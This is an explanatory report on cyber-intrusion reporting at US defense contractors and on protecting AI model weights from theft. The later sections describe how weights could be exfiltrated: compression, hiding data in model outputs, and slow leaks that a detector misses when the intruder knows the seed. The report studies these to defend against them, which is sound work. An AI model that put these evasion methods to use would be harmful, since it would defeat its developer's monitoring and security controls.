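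The clause covered intrusions that "affect" Defense Department information on a contractor's systems. TRANSCOM meant this to include any intrusion that gave access to a system holding such information. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it that way. One airline thought it had to report an intrusion only if the intruder had stolen or corrupted the information, and another thought the clause covered only nonpublic information.

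The three firms with known intrusions each had a different reason for not reporting most of them:

- The technology firm with 24 intrusions had the clause in its contract only as an option, which TRANSCOM had never exercised.
- The other technology firm believed that the clause covered a single network run by a subcontractor. When the committee asked it to check, it found contract documents on several subcontractors' networks and on its own.
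- The airline decided that none of its four intrusions met the threshold, but sent TRANSCOM one report as a precaution.

Firms also had to recognize when an intruder was working for a state, since that was one of the clause's criteria. One contractor couldn't tell from the traces whether its four intrusions were the work of a state group. The Defense Department later told the committee that they were.

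Even as TRANSCOM read it, the clause left out the airlines that would matter most in a war. The command gives each airline points for the aircraft it promises. For long-range international passenger flights in 2011, more than 57% of the points went to airlines that did less than 0.01% of their business under the program. These airlines probably held almost no military information in peacetime, so an intruder could have spent months in their networks without triggering the clause.

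Members of DC3's exchange agreed to report certain intrusions within 72 hours of discovery, or as soon as was reasonably practicable. The second technology firm found the intruders itself but took between four and nearly seven months to report them. During that time, DC3 could not use the firm's evidence to help other companies search for them.

The agencies often didn't know whom a victim worked for. Under a 2011 agreement, the FBI had to tell the Pentagon when it learned that a foreign power had targeted a defense contractor. But contractors with security clearances alone numbered about 10,000, and an FBI agent who recognized one of them might still not know which part of the military depended on it. TRANSCOM could have supplied the names, but it first gave the FBI and the Air Force investigators a list on January 30, 2014, nine months after the inquiry began. The list contained 80 companies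 and didn't indicate which were critical.

The Air Force was responsible for supporting TRANSCOM, so its investigators were the natural link between the command and the FBI. They knew of 11 of the FBI's 15 state-linked events. They told the committee that most of the reports described only deceptive emails and didn't explain why the hackers had chosen the victim. They also said they gave priority to cases with a clear connection to the Air Force. Pentagon agencies needed the FBI's permission to pass on its information, but the FBI received no such request for any of the 15 events.

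DC3 withheld the names of companies that reported to it unless another agency explained in writing why it needed them. TRANSCOM objected that without a name, it could not tell whether the victim was one of its contractors, and so whether to ask for it. DC3's agreement with the companies contained an exception for national security, but TRANSCOM had never used it. The committee found no rule barring the agencies from informing TRANSCOM.

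Similar gaps persisted for years. *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon handles such reports. Some contractors connect directly to the military's network, and the teams that watch these connections recorded intrusions in their own database. DC3 officials didn't know that the database included contractors' cases. According to a later GAO update, the offices began sharing this information in 2023, and DC3 now presents contractors' reports to the other agencies twice a week.

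### From TRANSCOM's clause to the 72-hour rule

When the inquiry became public, General Paul Selva, who led TRANSCOM, said the command would now require contractors to report breaches, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). The command had already been adding such a requirement to contracts for almost four years, so the main task was to fix the requirement's wording and scope. Ten months later, Selva and his likely successor told the committee that the command's security had improved, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015).

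Congress changed the law in December 2014. An earlier provision, which the committee had written, covered only systems with certain Defense Department information, so it had the same gap as TRANSCOM's clause. The new section of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems*, created a category of "operationally critical contractors", companies that the Pentagon designates as critical for transport or logistics in an emergency. They must "rapidly" report incidents on any of their networks, including those they use only for commercial business, but the law doesn't specify a deadline in hours.

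The 72-hour limit comes from a clause that the Pentagon puts in most of its contracts, except those solely for ordinary off-the-shelf products. The current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires a report when a contractor discovers an incident that affects any of the following:

- protected but unclassified defense information;
- a system that holds or transmits such information;
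- the contractor's ability to provide support that its contract identifies as operationally critical.

This is wider than TRANSCOM's old clause, but the third item still seems narrower than the law. For example, the law requires a designated airline to report a state intruder in its reservation system, even if that system holds no protected information and flights run normally. An airline that looked only at its contract might conclude that the intruder had not affected its ability to fly for the military, and not report it.

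The clause also helps later investigators by requiring a contractor to search its other systems for signs of the same incident, send any malware it has isolated to DC3, and keep copies of the affected machines and relevant network recordings for at least 90 days after its report. These duties also apply to subcontractors that handle protected information or provide critical support. A subcontractor has to report directly to the Pentagon and give the company above it the report number, but the clause doesn't require it to share the contents.

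The rule survived an overhaul of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations in the summer of 2026. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) keeps both the clause and the 72-hour limit. It tells officials not to treat an incident report, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security, which removes one reason for a company to stay silent. It also suspends the next phase of a program to certify contractors' security, which was due to begin in November 2026.

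A 2022 law will extend reporting duties to companies in other critical sectors. Once CISA completes the detailed rules, they will have to report substantial incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) gave September as the target. The rules were still not final on September 4, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) described the changes they expected.

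### The clock starts at discovery

All of these deadlines begin when the company discovers the incident, so they don't shorten the time before discovery. The eight contractors that knew of no intrusion would have had nothing to report under the current rules either.

Many companies also miss the deadline. DC3 received more than 1,500 mandatory reports from 2015 through 2021. From a sample of them, GAO estimated that 51% arrived more than four days after discovery and 20% more than 20 days after. In about 55% of the reports, the company didn't yet know whether the attack had succeeded. DC3 officials told GAO that expecting complete information within three days was unrealistic, and that complete reports usually mattered more to them than fast ones. DC3 can't enforce the deadline, which is the job of the official who manages each contract.

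Part of the delay arises because the clause doesn't define "discovery". Some companies start counting only after an internal review confirms the incident, and that review can take weeks. During the SolarWinds campaign, several defense firms saw the malware on their systems but didn't report it, because they hadn't seen it run or send out data.

Suppose an intruder enters on January 1. An analyst notices a strange program on June 1, a review confirms the intrusion on June 22, and the company reports it on June 25. The report is on time if discovery means the confirmation, but 21 days late if it means the analyst's first observation. The Pentagon hears of the intruder 175 days after the break-in. If the company had met the deadline under the strictest reading of the rule, the Pentagon would have heard after 154 days.

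GAO recommended that the Pentagon find ways to get faster and more complete reports from companies. GAO now considers this done, because the Pentagon has been briefing companies on reporting since 2023 and offers them free security services. These measures may help, but the May 2024 version of the clause still doesn't define "discovery". The Pentagon's reports of incidents on its own networks have a similar gap, with 91% of those from 2015 through 2021 lacking a discovery date.

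### What two lists can say about a third

The inquiry produced two lists of intrusions from two kinds of observer. In principle, researchers can use the overlap between such lists to estimate how many intrusions neither observer noticed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

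Suppose there are 100 intrusions. The victims notice 30 of them, and an agency independently notices 20. If the agency is equally likely to notice any intrusion, about 30% of its 20 cases, or six, will also be on the victims' list. An analyst who sees only the two lists can use this overlap to estimate the total. The victims noticed six of the agency's 20 cases, so they probably noticed about 30% of all intrusions. If their 30 cases are about 30% of the total, there were about 100 intrusions.

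This simple calculation fails when the lists have nothing in common, because it would require dividing by zero. A correction named after the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids that and works better for short lists:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of intrusions on both, and N is the estimated total. With the contractors' 11 state-linked intrusions and the FBI's nine successful ones, the numerator is 12 × 10 = 120. The result then depends entirely on the overlap:

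| Intrusions on both lists | Different intrusions found | Estimated total | Estimated number nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 119 | 99 |
| 1 | 19 | 59 | 40 |
| 3 | 17 | 29 | 12 |

A single match halves the estimate, so using the method on these lists requires knowing exactly which intrusions appear on both.

### Whether the TRANSCOM lists overlap

The Senate Armed Services Committee's press release, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, reaches 20 intrusions by adding "at least nine other" intrusions from the agencies to 11 from the contractors. Taken literally, this means that the two lists don't overlap, which gives an estimated total of 119 intrusions.

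The full report is less definite and describes no case-by-case comparison of the contractors' list with the FBI's. The Air Force investigators could match their cases to the FBI's, but the Defense Security Service and DC3 could not. A footnote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's report therefore says that the total number of intrusions known across the government "cannot be determined".

At least one intrusion seems to be on both the contractors' list and the FBI's. TRANSCOM knew of one intrusion on the contractors' list, from the airline, and one on the FBI's list, also from the contractor itself. But it had received only two direct reports by August 2013, and the one from the shipping company seems to have concerned an affiliate outside the group of 79. If so, the airline reported the intrusion that TRANSCOM knew of on both lists. The lists then contain at most 19 different intrusions,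 and TRANSCOM knew of one of them, as the Senate report's introduction says.

That inference isn't certain. The airline had sent the same report to the Defense Security Service, which listed no state-linked intrusion that TRANSCOM also knew about. The service's records were incomplete, so it may have missed the case. Or the report may have been about the airline's August 2013 intrusion, which was too late for the FBI's list.

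The estimate also depends on which lists are compared. The committee wrote that, between them, the agencies knew of nearly all 20 intrusions, including most of those on the contractors' list. If they knew of 19, including ten of the contractors' 11, the formula gives a total of about 21, which would mean almost no intrusions went undiscovered. That result would be misleading. The agencies knew of many cases only because the contractors had told DC3, and the formula would count those reports as independent discoveries by the agencies.

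### Why the result is only an illustration

The formula assumes that both observers watched the same firms over the same period. The contractors' list covers 11 firms in the first half of 2013, plus one later case, while the FBI's covers 79 firms over 12 months. The two periods overlap by only five months. If the FBI's nine intrusions were spread evenly over its firms and months, about half an intrusion (9 × 11/79 × 5/12 ≈ 0.5) would fall within the firms and months that both lists cover. The lists could therefore easily have no intrusions in common even if the contractors had noticed every intruder, so the lack of overlap is very weak evidence of how many they missed.

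The dates also mean different things because the committee asked the contractors when intrusions had happened but asked the FBI when it had warned the victims. A company warned in August 2012 may have had the intruder in its network since 2011.

The two sides also did not work independently. Once the FBI warns a company about an intrusion, the company can add it to its own list. The resulting match does not reflect the company's ability to detect intruders, and it makes the estimate too low. In a few of the FBI's cases the company had contacted the bureau first, which has the same effect. Careless intruders also lower the estimate, because both sides are likely to notice them, while careful ones may appear on neither list. The estimate could be too high if companies remove some intruders before the FBI has a chance to see them.

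Comparing victims instead of intrusions shows how unstable such estimates are. DC3 knew of successful intrusions at six of the 79 firms between June 2012 and May 2013, and all six were among the 16 firms that the FBI had warned. The formula therefore gives a total of 16 victims, which would mean that the FBI had missed none. The periods match this time, but DC3 received reports only from members of its exchange, and its six victims may have been unusually easy for the FBI to notice. With only six victims, the FBI could also have noticed all of them by chance. If it noticed only 60% of victims overall, the probability of this would be about 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05).

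To produce a usable estimate, the committee would have to ask all 79 firms about the same 12 months and record who noticed each intrusion before being told of it. Somebody would then have to match the cases by machine and date, which DC3 and the Defense Security Service couldn't do in 2013. The estimate would still leave out intruders that neither the firms nor the agencies could detect, an omission that also makes published dwell times too short.

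## How long it would take to steal model weights

Investigators know of 20 to 30 GB stolen from each of QinetiQ, RUAG and the Australian engineering firm. The weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model, can take up a terabyte (1,000 GB) or more. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so they are an obvious target for state intruders. Their size may give their owner more time to notice the theft.

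### How weights differ from weapons documents

A contractor's secrets are spread over thousands of drawings, test reports and emails. Most of these files are small, and a single one can be worth stealing. A model's weights are a few very large files, and most of their value lies in a complete copy. The model passes every input through all its layers in turn, so a copy with a third of the layers missing would barely work. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one.

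Discovering a weights theft late can therefore still be useful. An intruder stopped after copying two-thirds of the weights may have nothing usable, whereas one stopped two-thirds of the way through a document theft keeps the documents already copied.

An AI company also has few legitimate reasons to send its weights elsewhere. Contractors send drawings to suppliers and customers every day, while an AI company's customers normally receive only the model's answers. The company copies weights to new data centers and cloud partners, but it can plan and approve those transfers in advance. A large unexplained transfer is therefore a clearer warning sign than it would be at a contractor. Brown and colleagues add that odd traffic is easier to recognize on servers running a model because they do one narrow job, but that their workload varies so much that it could hide a theft.

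Once a complete copy of the weights has left, the company has no real remedy, because it can reset stolen passwords but can't switch off a model on someone else's computers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, points out that stolen weights work immediately, whereas a thief with aircraft designs still has to build the aircraft. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), says that by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had already "irreversibly leaked".

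Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. The mark survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Such a mark could help a company trace the theft, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the copy.

### From two hours to three years

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte. The weights then take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table also shows slower rates.

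| Average rate | Data per day | Time to copy 1 TB | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 10,800 GB | 2.2 hours | – |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1,080 GB | 22 hours | – |
| 6.6 Mbit/s | 71 GB | 14 days | Mandiant's median dwell time for all 2025 cases |
| 0.76 Mbit/s | 8.2 GB | 122 days | Mandiant's median for espionage |
| 0.24 Mbit/s | 2.5 GB | 393 days | Average for BRICKSTORM intrusions |
| 0.09 Mbit/s | 1 GB | 1,000 days | RUAG's peak day |

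Transfer time is proportional to the size of the weights. Brown and colleagues use a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB, which would take 3.6 times as long as 1 TB at any of these rates.

A fast theft should be easy to notice. At 100 Mbit/s, intruders would finish within a day, but in that time they would move more than 40 times as much data out of the company as RUAG is known to have lost. At the rate of RUAG's peak day, the theft would take nearly three years, and few intruders can count on staying that long.

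An intruder who spreads the theft over 122 days needs only 0.76 Mbit/s, less than a sixth of what Brown and colleagues assume for a single video stream. AI services often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). If a service sends out 300 GB a day, the theft would add less than 3% to that traffic. A long dwell time therefore removes much of the protection that the weights' size provides.

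The intruder can't use the whole dwell time for copying, because reaching the data takes time (about eight months at RUAG). If reaching the weights takes half of the 122 days, the required rate doubles to about 1.5 Mbit/s, which is still low. The 122-day median also comes from companies of all kinds, and an AI company that watches its weights closely may detect an intruder sooner.

As a rough estimate, suppose defenders have the same chance of noticing the intruder every day, and the median time to detection is 122 days. The probability that the intruder goes unnoticed for *T* days is then 0.5^(*T*/122), which is 84% for a 30-day theft and about 0.3% for a 1,000-day theft. The true probability should be lower for fast thefts, because large transfers attract attention. It could be higher for slow ones, because published medians exclude intruders nobody has found.

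Weights that leak out over months or years may also lose their value before the copy is complete, as Rinberg and colleagues note. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, it falls by only 29% during a 122-day theft, so the thief still gets most of the value. During a 1,000-day theft it falls by 94%, and the thief might do better to train a similar model. Faster progress would help the defender by shortening the time in which a theft is worthwhile.

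### Limits on outgoing data

A company can limit how much data leaves the systems holding its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it over the network. With a limit of 1 GB a day, an intruder who stays for 122 days gets at most 122 GB, or 12% of a 1 TB model. The limit has to cover the whole data center, because an intruder who controls many servers could take a small part from each.

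In RAND's 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues had already recommended work on such limits. They defined five security levels by the attackers a company can withstand. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers most operations by leading state groups, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 4 includes hardware-enforced limits on output, which an intruder who takes over the software can't lift.

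Some of the experts RAND consulted considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft of weights. The company expected to lower the limits until even an attacker with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. The announcement didn't give the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

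For this work, Anthropic also had to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. That knowledge may be as useful as the limit itself, because it helps staff recognize a connection that shouldn't exist, as Kawasaki's auditors did.

But the security standard that Anthropic applied in 2025 covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state operations, and excluded state programs that specifically target the company. Anthropic reasoned that the model shouldn't make those programs much more dangerous. Many of the intruders who spent months inside defense contractors probably worked for state programs that chose their targets this way.

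The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts weights in isolated parts of the network called "Weight Enclaves". Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would be impractically slow "even if attempts go undetected". The draft therefore doesn't rely on detecting intruders quickly, though it also calls for monitoring.

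Any larger transfer between enclaves has to travel on encrypted physical media. This may make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centers, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

### Why a public service is harder to limit

A limit works best where little data has to leave, such as in a storage system or an internal research network. A popular public service needs a much higher one. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that is 3 TB a day. Without other defenses, a limit that allows this much traffic would also allow someone to take a 1 TB model in eight hours. Services that send images, audio or video need an even higher limit because they send far more data per user.

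The experts on both sides of RAND's dispute were therefore partly right. Limits can protect stored weights very effectively without much disruption, but a limit alone gives weak protection to a service with millions of users.

Companies can lower the limit by compressing the model's answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that this favors the defender, because text generally compresses better than weights. It also suggests keeping the most capable models behind weaker ones, which would write the full replies and ask the stronger models only questions with very short answers, so that little data has to leave the most protected systems. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they cross the boundary.

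RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 data centers for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. The researchers believe companies could build them today with proven technology, a marked change from RAND's 2024 assessment. But these centers would have limited connectivity and software that rarely changes, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect the copies of a model that serve the general public.

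Government standards are still at an early stage. A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the level 5 draft and a government framework for AI data centers. NIST has also published a first draft of SP 800-239, its security analysis of such centers, according to the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, but stressed that no public information confirmed this.

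### Detecting weights hidden in normal answers

An AI service has to send answers to its users, so an intruder who controls the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Hiding data in ordinary-looking messages is called steganography. A filter that looks for strange text will miss it if the answers still read normally.

Defenders can check an answer for hidden data by generating it again. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among the likely ones. If the company records the "seed" that generates the random numbers, a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the result. Any hidden data has to change some of the tokens, so the two answers would differ.

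The comparison is imperfect because small rounding differences between computers occasionally change a token in an answer nobody has tampered with. Rinberg and colleagues measured these differences to work out how much data an intruder could hide among them. For one model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the information in the output could covertly carry stolen data. For a service that sends out about 1 TB a day, this raises the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200.

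That is longer than the 122-day median for espionage but shorter than the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM. The result also holds only if the intruder hasn't taken over the checking server, the logs are reliable, and the weights can't leave the data center another way. Because intruders often tamper with such safeguards, the company would have to keep the checking system well separated from the servers it checks.

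A single mismatched token is poor evidence of theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports tests on four models in which 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm for every mismatch would give analysts too many false alarms to handle. The paper's detector looks for mismatches that rounding errors rarely cause and adds up the evidence over many answers.

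In simplified form, the detector keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts.

Suppose q is 5% and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.9, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.9. If 5% of answers are suspicious, as expected, the average factor is 1 (0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9), so the score doesn't tend to rise. If the share increases to 20%, the score typically passes 200 after about 41 answers.

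The detector raises an alarm when its score reaches 200. If the estimate of q is sound, the chance that honest traffic ever reaches that score is at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Including the risk of a bad estimate, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. This matters to a company watching for a slow theft over months, when even rare false alarms add up. The guarantee no longer holds if the users' questions or the server software change and the company doesn't measure the normal rate again.

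The detector raised an alarm in every test against a simulated intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic. An intruder who knew the seed and leaked data very slowly was harder to detect. On two of the four models, the detector missed all or nearly all of these leaks over 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow the theft of weights enough but wouldn't prevent the theft of small secrets. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so companies would still need to test the method on leading models.

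### Compression and smaller models

All the transfer times above assume the thief has to copy the full 1 TB. A thief may be able to compress the weights first and repair the damage later by training the copy further. Thieves can compress a model more than AI companies do, because the companies' compressed models have to stay fast and accurate in use.

Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to about a sixteenth of its original size, or 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining, the compressed model scored 1.6 percentage points lower than the original on a general-knowledge test. They estimate that compression could shorten a theft from months to days.

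The model in the table already uses one byte per parameter instead of two, so compression would shrink it by a factor of about seven, to 144 GB. Copying it at 1 GB a day would take 144 days instead of 1,000. With the constant daily chance of detection used earlier, the probability of finishing unnoticed rises from 0.3% to 44%. A company that bases its limit on the size of the uncompressed files may therefore greatly overestimate its protection.

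It is uncertain whether these results apply to leading models. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 7 billion lost much more accuracy at a similar level of compression, though it also received less retraining. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress but didn't fully test this. The thief would also need computing power for the retraining, and compressing the weights on the victim's servers would create extra activity that defenders could notice. An attempt to make the weights harder to compress had an effect of only 3% to 10%.

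Smaller models have the same weakness even without compression. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 100 GB, which someone could copy in about 12 days at 0.76 Mbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit only works if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and they call for other protections where they aren't.

### Other copies, insiders and training methods

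A limit at one data center doesn't protect copies elsewhere. RAND warned in 2024 that thieves can still get the weights from a less secure copy, however well the main system is protected. It recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, which is difficult for a company whose models also run on cloud partners' servers.

In 2025 Anthropic required such partners to have equivalent security controls, including access approval, activity logs and protections against insiders. Its published list doesn't specifically mention limits on outgoing data, though the list may not be complete. A model's developer may also depend on its partner to notice an intruder, as a large contractor depends on its suppliers.

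Network limits don't stop someone who carries the data out of the building. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so an insider with access to the right machine wouldn't need 122 days. The transfers on physical media in the level 5 draft create a similar risk, which is one reason the draft requires two authorized people for critical operations. Some experts told RAND that a company had to cut the number of employees with access to weights to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded from the threats it covered insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it.

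A state might steal the methods behind a model instead of its weights. Training methods can exist in source code, internal documents and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these methods have no natural "size defense", and that some of the most important ideas could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Even a complex training pipeline may consist of only tens of thousands of lines of code. If 50,000 lines take up 2.5 MB, an intruder could transfer them out in under half a minute at 0.76 Mbit/s, so a limit designed to delay the theft of a terabyte would make almost no difference.

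Stolen training methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply them. But a state with those resources could use the methods to improve several generations of its own models. Training methods resemble weapons documents far more than weights do, because the files are small, many employees need them, and even a partial set is valuable, as with the trade secrets a Google engineer stole. The long intrusions at defense contractors are therefore a better guide to the theft of training methods than to the theft of weights.

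## Who would notice a theft of model weights

The best-documented thefts from AI companies are of documents and internal discussions. There is no publicly known case of a state intruder copying the weights of a leading model. Perhaps nobody has managed it, but a company could also have missed the theft, or noticed it and kept quiet.

### An engineer at Google

Google took 19 months to discover the first thefts by an employee, Linwei Ding, who worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he pasted text from internal files into the Notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He started on May 21, 2022, and by May 2, 2023 he had taken more than 500 files about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. Meanwhile,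 a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai.

Google had controls that might have caught Ding. It logged file transfers to storage services and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Passing the data through Notes helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

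On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently didn't look for older uploads then. Around December 29, after Ding had resigned, Google learned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing in November. It then searched his network history and found the 500 files, 587 days after the first upload.

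The search worked because Google still had records from May 2022. A company that keeps logs for 90 days would have found only the December upload. The case counts as internal detection, although the news from Beijing prompted the search. It is not clear from the indictment how that news reached Google.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His sentence was one day short of a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing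 AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained spy would presumably have made fewer mistakes and been harder to detect. But Ding had permission to read many of these files, and 500 PDFs are tiny compared with a model's weights. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company might miss the theft of its training methods than of how it might miss a terabyte of weights leaving its network.

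### A break-in that OpenAI did not report

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), which relays a New York Times story based on two people familiar with the incident.

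OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023 that a hacker had accessed internal details about the company's AI, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Fortune (2024) reports that they did not tell the FBI and that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government. The public found out on July 4, 2024, about 15 months later. It is not publicly known how OpenAI noticed the hacker or how long the hacker had been inside by then.

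OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but the Senate inquiry showed that a victim can't always recognize a state group from its traces. If a company makes that judgment without consulting an agency, the agency has no chance to recognize the intruder's server or tools from another case.

A more recent incident involved use of a model rather than theft of its weights. According to the trade magazine Security Management, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was investigating claims of unauthorized access to Mythos, a model it had released only to selected users because of its hacking abilities. The company can cut off any unauthorized users it finds.

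### What an agency could see

An intelligence agency that watches a command-and-control server could see stolen weights arrive, but it would have more trouble recognizing them than a contractor's drawings, which often carry the owner's name. Weights are long lists of numbers, and a careful thief encrypts them. The sender's internet address may not identify the victim either, because AI companies run many of their models on machines rented from cloud providers.

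The volume of data could make the theft easier to notice, unless the thief splits the transfer among many servers. A server that receives a terabyte from a single source stands out more than one that receives 20 GB.

Once the agency has identified the victim, it should have little trouble finding the right person to call. Perhaps a dozen companies in the world train the most capable models, compared with more than 100,000 companies in the US defense industry. The agencies also already know the leading AI companies well. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer about their models' progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal this work.

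Security clearances may be less of an obstacle than they were at QinetiQ, where the Navy's agent couldn't explain who the hackers were. Several AI companies do classified work for the US government and so need cleared employees. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But the companies don't publish how many of their people have clearances, or whether the engineers who would search the network after a warning do.

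Fast detection and response matter more for model weights than they did for contractors' data. Suppose an intruder is copying 1 TB of weights at an even rate over 122 days, and an agency notices on day 30. If the agency warns the company at once and the company takes six weeks to find the malware, as the specialists at RUAG did, the theft stops on day 72, after 59% of the weights have been copied. If the agency first watches for three months to learn about other victims, the intruder finishes copying before anyone finds the malware. The usual argument for watching quietly is therefore much weaker. The company could also cut its outgoing connections on the day it is warned, but that would interrupt its service.

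### US and allied arrangements at the end of 2026

The NSA's AI Security Center, created in 2023, is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also warns defense contractors. It mainly publishes advice on protecting AI systems and works with companies on their security. There is no public count of the warnings it has given to AI companies.

In June 2026, a presidential memo told national security agencies to guard leading models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). An executive order that month gave the NSA a role in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" (SecureWorld, *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*). In August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. Its deputy director did not name the companies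 in the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Testing a company's unreleased model puts the NSA in regular contact with the company and gives the agency a better chance of recognizing a stolen copy, but it does not let the agency see the network where the company keeps the model.

The order also created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, described in the Federal Register (2026) as a voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse is meant to share flaws that AI systems find in software. That could help an AI company fix a flaw before an intruder uses it, but sharing flaws is different from warning a particular company that an intruder is already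 inside.

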